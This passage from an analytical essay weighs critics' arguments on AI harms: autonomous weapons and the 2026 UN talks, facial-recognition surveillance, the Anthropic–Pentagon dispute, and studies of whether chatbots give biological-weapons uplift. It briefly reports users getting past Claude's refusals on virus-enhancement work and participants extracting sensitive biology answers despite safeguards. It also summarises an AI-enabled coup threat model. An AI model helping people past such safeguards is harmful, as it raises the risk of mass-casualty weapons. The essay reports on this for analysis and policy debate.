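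Her distinction helps interpret the figures above. The 80% success rate in Ukraine measures how often a drone reaches the target its pilot chose, not how often the pilot chose well. The officers' figure for Lavender has a deeper problem, because they tested the software against their own view of who belonged to an armed group, and being linked to such a group does not by itself make someone a lawful target.

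Suchman is equally sceptical of the word "autonomous". She and Jutta Weber, a German scholar of technology, argued in *Human-Machine Autonomies* (2016) that programmers, commanders, sensors and data together produce an attack, so autonomy is not a property of the machine alone. Calling the weapon autonomous, they argued, hides most of the people involved. Suchman's later chapter in Bächle and Bareis's *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) extends the demand for human control from military operations to democratic government.

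This creates a difficulty for the campaign she supports. A treaty has to define which weapons it covers, which is hard if autonomy is spread across a network of people and equipment. Accuracy in the narrow sense also matters more than her argument might suggest, because a drone that hits the tank its pilot chose, and not the house beside it, spares the people in the house.

### Did science-fiction images help the campaign?

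Solovyeva and Hynek are less sure than Buolamwini that the campaign kept its distance from science fiction. They argue that campaigners simplified a complicated class of weapon so that the public could understand and fear it. With *The Terminator* already in people's minds, this distorted the public's picture of the weapons and made it easier for opponents to dismiss the call for a ban.

They call the result "over-securitization". The campaign attracted a wide range of supporters and deepened the public's sense of danger, but it didn't produce a treaty. Fear had worked in the campaigns against landmines, cluster bombs and blinding lasers, and governments agreed to ban each of them in much less than ten years. The two researchers don't oppose a ban on autonomous weapons, but they suggest that experts should lead a calmer debate and aim for whatever modest rules most states can accept.

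Their account of the imagery is persuasive, but there is little evidence that the imagery kept the campaign from winning a treaty. They study a single campaign that had not succeeded, and other causes could explain the failure just as well. Autonomous weapons offer powerful states large military advantages, much larger than blinding lasers did. The images may also have attracted supporters whom a dry debate would not have reached.

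Scholars of these weapons still describe part of the danger as imaginary. Bächle and Bareis write that fully autonomous weapons beyond all human control "largely represent a conceptual possibility", and that the term is vague, leaving gaps that people fill with imagination. "Stochastic Parrots" makes a similar point about digital minds. Critics nevertheless continued their campaign against autonomous weapons, since they could dismiss the Terminator and still worry about existing weapons such as the Kargu-2.

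### The UN talks up to November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Any party can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement, but did not settle whether it would be binding. The group's Dutch chair repeatedly revised a draft, and in September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that it was good enough to start negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

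The experts finished on 5 September 2026. Their report characterises lethal autonomous weapons, affirms that compliance with international law requires human judgement and control, and includes restrictions on systems that can't comply. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) criticises Russia, the United States and others for weakening the report by removing references to ethics, to the design and development of weapons, and to whether a system is predictable, reliable and explainable. By then 76 states wanted negotiations, including a majority of the convention's parties.

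In August, the UN and the Red Cross appealed for urgent rules on autonomous weapons, warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", as The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. In October, 163 states supported a resolution on these weapons in a committee of the UN General Assembly. The Red Cross interprets the resolution as a call to negotiate, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and limits on the rest.

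The parties then met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November for a review conference, the convention's main decision-making meeting. Brazil and six other countries had proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement, and around 100 states backed binding rules. Løvold (2026) describes the last night of talks in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. At about two in the morning, the draft still contained a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected. By half past three, delegates had changed "negotiate" to "elaborate" and deleted the prohibitions.

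The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist who studies military AI, called it a "damp squib outcome". Løvold, who favours a treaty, blames both the United States and Russia for the outcome, but diplomats cited by Antena 3 say the Americans sought a compromise while Russia obstructed the talks.

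Solovyeva and Hynek had recommended a lowest-common-denominator strategy, and Løvold uses almost the same phrase to criticize what the conference produced. Some states argued that existing humanitarian law was enough, and Russia would not accept even the verb "negotiate", so fear of the Terminator does not explain the result. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Geo News, 2026) reports that nearly 130 countries had agreed in September on a text defining these weapons, so the governments that resisted a treaty were not treating the subject as fiction.

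Tegmark wants the frustrated majority to take the issue to another forum, and some observers and former military officers say states should consider doing so. Supporters of a ban on cluster bombs left the convention this way and had their treaty by 2008. A treaty made elsewhere would not need Russia's consent, but it would bind only the countries that joined, and Russia, the United States and Israel would probably stay out.

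## Why do critics count mass surveillance as a present harm?

Critics who want to ban autonomous weapons usually admit that they are trying to prevent a future harm. They seldom say this about mass surveillance, which they list with biased software and badly paid data work as a harm that already exists. Some of that harm clearly does exist. American police have jailed people because facial recognition software misidentified them, and the Chinese government has used software to pick people for detention. But nobody has yet seen a state that follows every resident all day, that represses them with hardly any human help, or that its people can never remove.

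Critics often count both documented harms and possible ones as present. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* contrasts distant speculation with "real and present" harms that researchers have studied rigorously. Its first example is that face recognition "can be used for tracking individuals and limiting basic freedoms", which is a claim about what somebody could do.

### Face recognition and its errors

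Buolamwini and Gebru published "Gender Shades" in 2018. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and sorted them by gender and skin tone. They ran the photographs through commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess whether a face is male or female. No program was wrong more than 0.8% of the time for lighter-skinned men, but the error rates for darker-skinned women ran from 20.8% to 34.7%. The study showed that a program can have a good average score and still fail one group badly. It could not measure how often police would arrest the wrong person, because the programs did not identify anyone.

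Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in a 2019 paper. All three companies had released new versions of their systems, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had dropped by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's system, which the first study had left out, misclassified 31% of these women.

Later that year the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 facial recognition algorithms on about 18 million photographs. When checking whether two photographs showed the same person, many algorithms wrongly matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. In searches of a large database, though, some of the most accurate algorithms showed no measurable gap. The size of the bias therefore depends a lot on which product the police buy and how they set it. In 2025 Britain's National Physical Laboratory reported that, at one setting,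 the software British police use to search their national database returned false matches for 0.04% of white subjects, 4% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects.

A search of millions of faces will usually turn up somebody who looks like the suspect, and the danger is that officers will treat this lookalike as the culprit. By January 2025 the Washington Post had found at least eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match, including Robert Williams and Porcha Woodruff in Detroit. In most cases officers had skipped a basic check, such as asking for an alibi. The true number is probably higher, because police often don't disclose that they used the software. Detroit settled with Williams in 2024 and agreed to stop arresting people based on a match alone.

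The errors that Buolamwini and Gebru found in facial analysis software are the best-documented part of the critics' case, but they are weak evidence that total surveillance is coming, because a state that wants to follow everybody needs software that works. Fixing every error would end the harm they cause but make total surveillance easier. Buolamwini has made this point, and she wants limits on accurate systems too.

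### Clearview, Xinjiang and the United States

Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs from social media and other websites without asking anyone, and sold police a tool for searching them by face. When the New York Times exposed it in January 2020, the company claimed that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had used the tool. Several European regulators have since fined it, and in 2022 it agreed to stop selling its database to most private American buyers. Anyone with a public photograph online may be in the database, so the collection already involves a very large number of people, though most of them will never feel any consequence from it.

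The gravest case is Xinjiang, the region in north-west China where most Uyghurs live. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app connected to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a system that pooled data on the region's residents. The app directed officials to investigate 36 types of people, including those who avoided the front door or had stopped mixing with their neighbours. According to internal documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists released that November, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" camps and arrested 706. The Chinese government has described the camps as voluntary vocational training to prevent terrorism.

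Critics often call the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang predictive policing, and it is hard to think of a clearer present harm. Yet the software was crude, and much of it seems to have worked by simple rules. The government also hired tens of thousands of police, built checkpoints and sent officials to stay in Uyghur homes. Xinjiang shows that a state can use pooled data to run mass detention, but it is weak evidence on whether a state could do this with few people.

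In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues looked for a broader effect by comparing Chinese government contracts for face recognition with records of local unrest. Local governments bought more of the technology after protests, and places that had bought more later had fewer protests when the weather was good for protesting. That is decent evidence that the technology helps to suppress dissent. But cameras did not stop crowds in several Chinese cities from marching against Covid restrictions in November 2022. Police later tracked down some of the protesters, partly through phone data, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

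In the United States, the news site 404 Media revealed in 2025 that immigration officers were using a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to check the faces of people they stopped against a database of about 200 million images. That year, the State Department began using AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for apparent support for Hamas, so it could cancel their visas. In The Indian Express's *'Ethics precedes regulation'*, Margaret Mitchell cited news that Google had given the government Gmail data without appropriate subpoenas. She recommended encryption that even the company can't undo, and praised Whittaker's Signal for refusing to build a back door.

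### Is the label fair?

Anyone who fears that another government will copy the mass surveillance in Xinjiang is making a prediction, but it requires no new invention, only a government with the motive and the money. That makes it far stronger than most forecasts about technology.

Surveillance also differs from most anticipated harms because the expectation of being watched can itself hurt people. Someone who stays away from a demonstration for fear of the cameras is harmed even if nobody ever looks at the footage. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped suddenly after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance. So critics are right to count some of this fear as part of the present harm, though the same reasoning could apply to people who lose sleep over extinction.

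The label "present harm" is misleading when it makes a much larger claim seem as certain as the documented cases. Wrongful arrests in Detroit don't make it likely that American cities will soon track every resident, and surveillance in Xinjiang doesn't show that a government can automate its police. Critics who make those claims should argue for them separately, as Buolamwini did when she reasoned from faulty classifiers to faulty weapons.

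### Two accounts of a watched society

Whittaker largely avoids the problem because she starts from how the industry makes its money. In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), she argued that the celebrated AI advances of the previous decade came mostly from data and computing power that a few technology companies already controlled, and much less from new science. At a TechCrunch conference in 2023, she called AI a "surveillance technology". She reasoned that companies watch people to get data, then sell the resulting systems to employers, governments and border forces, and that those systems produce more data about people. If a camera labels somebody a liar, that record can follow the person even if it is false.

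She has since extended the argument to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. An agent that books a concert and tells your friends about it needs access to your browser, payment card, calendar and messages. In her view, this access would undo the protection that encrypted apps offer. She runs such an app, so she has a stake in this, but the technical point is sound.

On this account, surveillance is a present harm because it funds the industry, with the state as another customer. The argument fits advertising companies better than companies that rely on subscriptions, although OpenAI began putting advertisements in ChatGPT in 2026. It also doesn't explain how collecting data leads to ruling people by fear, which depends on politics and courts at least as much as on business.

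Several safety researchers fear something very similar under other names. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord counts an "unrecoverable dystopia" as an existential catastrophe. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains one way this could happen. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. In Leipzig in October 1989, the East German security forces let a huge demonstration pass, and the regime fell soon afterwards. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group controlling them would no longer need anyone else's consent. Finnveden and two other co-authors had argued in 2022 that sufficiently advanced AI could keep such a regime's aims fixed for millions of years, because machines can copy their instructions exactly and do not die.

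In these stories, as in the critics' accounts, a human ruler gives the orders and relies heavily on cameras and databases, and no machine has aims of its own. The safety writers, however, assume AI that can replace most of a state's staff, which does not exist, and they care most about whether the regime would be permanent. Critics ask who is already under surveillance and who profits from it. They would also mistrust some of the remedies. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers making everyone wear a device with cameras and microphones, as a possible defence against anyone building a weapon that could end civilisation. Bostrom acknowledged the danger of tyranny, but Whittaker would see such a world as itself the catastrophe.

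### Anthropic against the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic, a company founded by AI safety researchers, went to court over its refusal to help with mass surveillance. Its model Claude had been available on a platform run by the data company Palantir since late 2024. According to Scientific American, Claude was by public accounts the first large language model inside classified systems. The US Defense Department wanted four leading AI companies to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes". After months of talks, Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

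Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the exceptions on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that the American government can already buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless on its own, but AI can automatically combine them into a full picture of anyone's life, across a whole population. So some mass surveillance may be legal only because the law is out of date. David Bader, a computer scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, made the same point in The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026). He said that profiling millions of Americans from billions of data points used to be computationally impractical but no longer is.

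Amodei's argument about surveillance is a forecast, since he did not claim that anyone had used Claude for it. His objection to autonomous weapons was narrower. He thought they might one day be critical for national defence, but that current AI was not reliable enough, and he offered to help make it more reliable.

The Pentagon denied that the dispute was about either use. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, the German broadcaster DW reported. An unnamed official told CNN that "legality is the Pentagon's responsibility as the end user", according to the newsletter Platformer. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly compared the exceptions to a supplier telling the military that it couldn't fly an aircraft on a particular mission.

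The Pentagon had a serious argument, because voters can remove a government but not a supplier. But Parnell's assurance covered only illegal surveillance, and Amodei was worried about surveillance that is legal. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University told Scientific American that the phrase "illegal surveillance of Americans" seems simple, but lawyers argue at length over its meaning. The Atlantic reported that in the last hours of the talks the Pentagon still wanted to use Claude to analyse bulk data about Americans. If so, the two sides were arguing about a specific use as well as a principle.

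Hegseth had given Amodei until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February to yield. He threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove its safeguards. Amodei refused and called the threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown* says that President Trump ordered government agencies to drop Anthropic at 3:47 p.m. that day, while negotiators were still talking. Hegseth then announced the designation, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. After criticism, it added wording against the intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

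On 9 March, Anthropic sued in two courts (Hendrix, 2026, *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*) because the government had designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled against one designation, finding "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*), but in September an appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) and Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explain how the laws differ.

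| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Northern California | Federal appeals court, Washington, DC |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person", with no need for bad intent |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 25 September 2026 |
| View of the motive | The government was punishing Anthropic for speaking out | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
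| Position in November 2026 | The judge's permanent injunction stands | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

The judges in Washington cited Claude's refusals to an agency's researchers and Anthropic's claim that a possible operation would break its terms of use. They accepted the Pentagon's fear that a refusal during combat could lead to deaths. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the government version of Claude after delivery. The majority thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

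Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear Anthropic's case, arguing in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse. Either way, the judges are deciding only when the Pentagon may shut out a supplier, and Congress would have to decide whether the government may use AI to assemble purchased data about Americans.

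### What critics made of the dispute

The critics were wary when Anthropic took up one of their oldest causes. Writing about the dispute in Bender and Hanna's newsletter, Hanna, Muldowney and Bender (2026) grouped Anthropic with OpenAI under the title *Let's Be Evil*, a reversal of Google's old motto, "Don't be evil". They asked whether an AI company was really standing up to the Trump administration.

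Heidy Khlaaf was blunter in press comments that the AI Now Institute collected. She told CBC that Anthropic had always fallen short in preventing harm to people, despite its reputation for safety. She told Vox it was "highly doubtful" that a company unable to guard its systems in benign cases could guard them in military and surveillance operations. Here she criticizes the safeguards and takes the danger of surveillance for granted.

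Privacy International's *The Anthropic and US Government conflict is larger than you think* argues that technology companies' red lines were convenient for recruitment, investment and marketing, but became inconvenient once the companies wanted to grow in the defence market. The campaign group concludes that the whole industry needs binding rules. The dispute gives this argument some support, because Anthropic lost a lot by keeping its line and the Pentagon found another supplier the same day.

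Anthropic's red line on domestic mass surveillance also protected only Americans, since Amodei said he supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. In *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans*, Kristina Irion, a law scholar in Amsterdam, calls for international rules against AI-powered mass surveillance. Uyghurs might also question the value of a limit on domestic surveillance in the US, since their own government watches them.

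### The EU's rules on face recognition

The European Union acted before the forecast came true. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places, with some exceptions. In practice this mostly means cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Lawmakers gave two reasons in the Act's preamble. Inaccurate systems can produce biased and discriminatory results, which researchers had documented. The cameras may also make much of the population feel constantly watched and discourage people from assembling, which was mostly an expectation.

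Police may still use the cameras to look for missing people and trafficking victims, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in a list of serious crimes. They need a national law that permits it and approval from a judge or independent authority, though in an emergency they can start first and apply within 24 hours. The Act also bans building face databases by indiscriminate scraping, as Clearview did, and using only a profile of someone to predict that they will commit a crime.

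Campaigners wanted a complete ban, and the European Parliament voted for one in June 2023 before governments negotiated exceptions. Campaigners complained that these exceptions would give police a legal basis for installing the cameras. Once the cameras are installed, a later government can widen the list of crimes they may be used for.

Hungary soon tested part of this forecast. In March 2025 its parliament passed a law that allowed Pride marches to be banned and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended. The law seemed likely to frighten people away, yet the march in Budapest that June was the largest the city had seen. Some lawyers thought the plan to use face recognition broke the Act. Others noted that the Act's ban on real-time use doesn't cover searching recorded footage afterwards.

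The ban has applied since February 2025. Police who search recorded footage face looser rules, including a requirement to get approval for each search for a suspect, and the EU has postponed those rules until December 2027. The Act exempts systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European version of the Pentagon's contract would be exempt.

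## Do critics believe that AI could help someone make a biological weapon?

In an AI-assisted biological attack, the AI wouldn't need ambitions of its own, because a human would be the attacker. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is no public evidence that an AI agent has ever started a biological weapons project by itself. Critics who object mainly to talk of digital minds could therefore easily accept this risk, and some do. Others call it hypothetical, or think the evidence is too limited to support policy.

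### "Hypothetical" weapons

Khlaaf and colleagues are the least patient with the subject. They complain of a "fixation on hypothetical CBRN weapons" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), and in *Mind the Gap* they call for more attention to military AI already in use.

Their best evidence is about regulation. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. They noted that almost no existing model reached these thresholds, and that developers had matched the performance of large models with far less computing power. The reporting rules also didn't cover current military uses of AI. They wanted governments to focus on data instead, by keeping personal information out of commercial models' training data and perhaps by separating military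 AI from commercial models altogether.

The complaint about thresholds was sound, though President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The paper is weaker on biological weapons. Khlaaf and her co-authors call it speculation that more powerful models will make such weapons easier to build, but they spend little time on the evidence for or against this. Their argument is mostly about priorities, and a government can restrict AI targeting and still guard against bioterrorism.

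Gebru, Bender and Hanna are harder to place. Their best-known objections are to imaginary minds and invented probabilities of doom, and neither settles whether AI could help a person make a biological weapon. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), by Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, urges researchers to stop trying to build a system that knows everything and instead build systems for defined tasks, for which engineers can develop safety protocols. That advice would suit this worry, since a system built for one task, such as booking trains, doesn't need to know virology. But this is an inference from their general view, and they could equally agree with Khlaaf that the subject distracts from worse things.

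### Uplift and the search engine

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) makes the most careful case that the evidence is thin. Its 13 co-authors include Kapoor, two people from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, and staff of the AI companies Cohere and Mistral AI. Those companies benefit if governments don't regulate their models, but the argument relies on published studies that anyone can check.

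The studies try to measure uplift, meaning how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with the other means available. A chatbot that correctly answers a question about growing bacteria adds little danger if a textbook or a search engine would have given the same answer. Kapoor and others call the extra danger "marginal risk", and in a 2024 paper on openly released models they argued that policy should depend on it. If researchers find that people learned alarming things from a chatbot, they haven't measured marginal risk unless a similar group tried the same task with only the internet.

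An early study failed this test because it had no internet-only group. In 2023, researchers gave chatbots to a few small groups of students with no scientific training and concluded that these systems would make pandemic agents "widely accessible". The RAND Corporation then ran a study that included an internet-only group. It randomly assigned 45 people to plan an imaginary attack with or without a chatbot, and the groups with the chatbot did not produce significantly better plans. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates and also found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but gave too few details for anyone to judge the result.

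All of these were tests of information and planning. Peppin and colleagues point out that an attacker would also need materials, equipment, practical skill and a way to release the agent, and that nobody had studied how better information affects those later stages. They concluded that the models of 2024 posed no immediate risk and that biological harm from AI was still a future risk. They wanted research on the whole chain of steps, with more attention to AI models built specially for biology, and they opposed compulsory tests that lack a sound method. They wrote that dismissing the risk "would be irresponsible".

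One difficulty with their position is the burden of proof. They quote Carl Sagan's rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but the claim that an AI could help someone the way a patient, well-read tutor helps a student is not very extraordinary. Small studies also tend to find nothing significant whether or not there is an effect. When the possible harm is a pandemic, a government might reasonably act on weaker evidence than a scientific journal would accept.

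The baseline matters too. If analysts compare each new model with what people already have, including last year's model, each model's contribution will look small even as the total grows. The RAND researchers avoided this by comparing the chatbot with the internet alone. That comparison becomes more artificial as search engines add AI answers to their results, but it is still the right way to measure what AI has added overall.

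### The 2025 laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with all chatbots blocked. The participants had to work out for themselves how to do a series of standard tasks, which used harmless materials but resembled the stages of producing a virus. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

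Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference far too small to mean anything. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at keeping cells alive, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%. They also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after the trial, and estimated that AI made a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made novices somewhat less likely to succeed or more than twice as likely. Under the model, there was about an 85% chance that AI helped at least a little.

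A panel of subject experts and skilled forecasters had expected more, predicting that 27% of the AI group would finish the core sequence, against 12% of the others. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single chatbot. Between the second week and the last, the AI users came to think the chatbots helped less, while the people without chatbots became more convinced that they were missing something.

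The trial can't show that AI gives no uplift, because so few people finished that the researchers had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also can't show how a real attacker would fare. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, which made it easier than it would be for a terrorist. But the participants were beginners with AI as well as biology. They had four hours of training in using chatbots, and 40% of those with access never showed a model a picture of their work. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst case.

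In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much bigger effect on computer-based tasks. Novices answered hard biology questions and did programming tasks, sometimes for many hours, and those with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The chatbot users beat experts on three of the four sets of questions where a comparison was possible, but the experts had no chatbots and at most half an hour per question. The study had only 57 novices across eight sets of tasks, but even the lower end of its interval is about as high as the top of the range in the laboratory.

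The obvious explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing something and can't easily learn from text. Researchers at RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, have since questioned whether it explains the whole gap. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examines the participants' conversations with the chatbots and finds that the models often gave wrong advice. It also reports that newer models give more accurate advice. If these findings are right, bad advice was part of what protected us in 2025, and that protection is weakening.

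Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and call inexperience in the laboratory a weak safeguard. They draw on about 60 years of laboratory work between them and their colleagues. That experience is some evidence, but better advice from AI does not necessarily mean that more novices will succeed in the laboratory. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models, so the best evidence on novices still comes from systems that are more than a year old.

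### What the developers report

The companies have become more worried about their own models. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its new ChatGPT agent as "High" for biological and chemical risk, which under its rules means the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this and was acting as a precaution. Anthropic had taken a similar precaution with Claude Opus 4 two months earlier.

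Anthropic's rating at that time drew partly on its own trial, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for obtaining a biological weapon. Some groups used an unrestricted Claude and others had only the internet, and the consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with a trial of this kind, although OpenAI had run its GPT-4 study the year before.

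Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models*, an outsider's notes on Anthropic's rules, describes CB-1 as the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known weapons of these kinds. CB-2 concerns new weapons, which would otherwise need extremely specialised experts.

| Date | Model | The developer's judgement |
|---|---|---|
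| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic could not rule out dangerous uplift and added safeguards |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI treated it as "High" as a precaution |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | CB-1 probably reached |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | CB-1 reached; CB-2 not reached, but with less confidence than before |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | CB-1 reached; CB-2 not reached |

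The 2025 entry for Claude is based on a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), and the June 2026 entry is based on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*. *Claude Fable 5* also says that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic judged that a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, would give limited help to people who couldn't otherwise make such weapons, though it was unsure.

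These ratings don't contradict the laboratory trial as directly as they seem to. A developer judges what a model can do, mostly from tests and expert opinion, and then decides how cautious to be, whereas Hong and colleagues measured what beginners achieved. A company's statement that it cannot rule something out reflects a decision about safety, which may be wise, rather than a measurement.

The companies also rate the risk of their own models. Calo's suspicion that frightening warnings make a product look powerful applies here, although a high rating also has a drawback for the company, which must then block questions that some honest biologists want to ask. Outsiders can check very little of this. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review, notes that Anthropic's finding on new weapons depended on tests that need a lot of human work. As far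 as the reviewers knew, the newest automated test for the new-weapons threshold dated from May 2026.

### Who would use it?

Most of the argument has been about novices, but the reported cases mainly involve people with expertise. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which researchers outside the United States had used Claude for work that could make viruses or toxins more dangerous. It closed the accounts, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发*. Some of the users had got around the restrictions after Claude refused their first requests. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, which relays reporting by the Guardian, adds that legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so the cases don't prove that anyone meant harm.

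Filippa Lentzos, who studies biological threats at King's College London, told the Guardian that in such hands AI amplifies expertise that already exists. Her point makes the laboratory trial somewhat less reassuring, because the lack of practical skill that may hold back a beginner won't hold back a trained virologist with government funding.

The evidence that AI could help amateurs is much weaker. In 2025, Indian police investigated a suspected plot in which a doctor and others had allegedly asked chatbots about a poison, but it isn't clear that the answers helped them. Brendan Walker-Munro, an Australian security researcher quoted by Lianhe Zaobao, says that having the instructions still doesn't mean someone can follow them. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that many scientists think existing precautions are enough.

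### Should governments restrict the models?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people will misuse AI. Their usual reason for calm is that they expect AI to change the economy slowly, because firms take years to adopt new tools. They admit that this doesn't apply to misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company first. Their views on misuse are thus separate from their doubts about AI escaping human control. In *AI as Normal Technology* they already made resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, their main answer to catastrophic risks.

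Narayanan and Kapoor defended this answer in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. The journalist Derek Thompson had argued that AI's risks in biology and hacking might justify stopping companies from selling dangerous models. They reply that such a policy is brittle because it relies on a single barrier. Governments can control nuclear weapons to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, but the methods for building AI are widely known, and models that anyone can download are at most months behind the best. To keep dangerous abilities out of circulation for longer, a government would have to license models, ban the release of some of them and perhaps control research. It would then face the same demand with every new technology.

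These critics would rather stop attackers at a later stage, when they need physical materials. Companies that make DNA to order can check what their customers are buying. Governments can track dangerous materials and pay trusted experts to look for gaps in these defences. These measures work whether the attacker learned from a chatbot, a textbook or a university course.

Zhang and colleagues give some evidence for this view, though they are clearly alarmed by their results. In their study, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards of the time. Companies have since strengthened those safeguards, but they can't apply them to a model that someone has downloaded and runs on their own computer.

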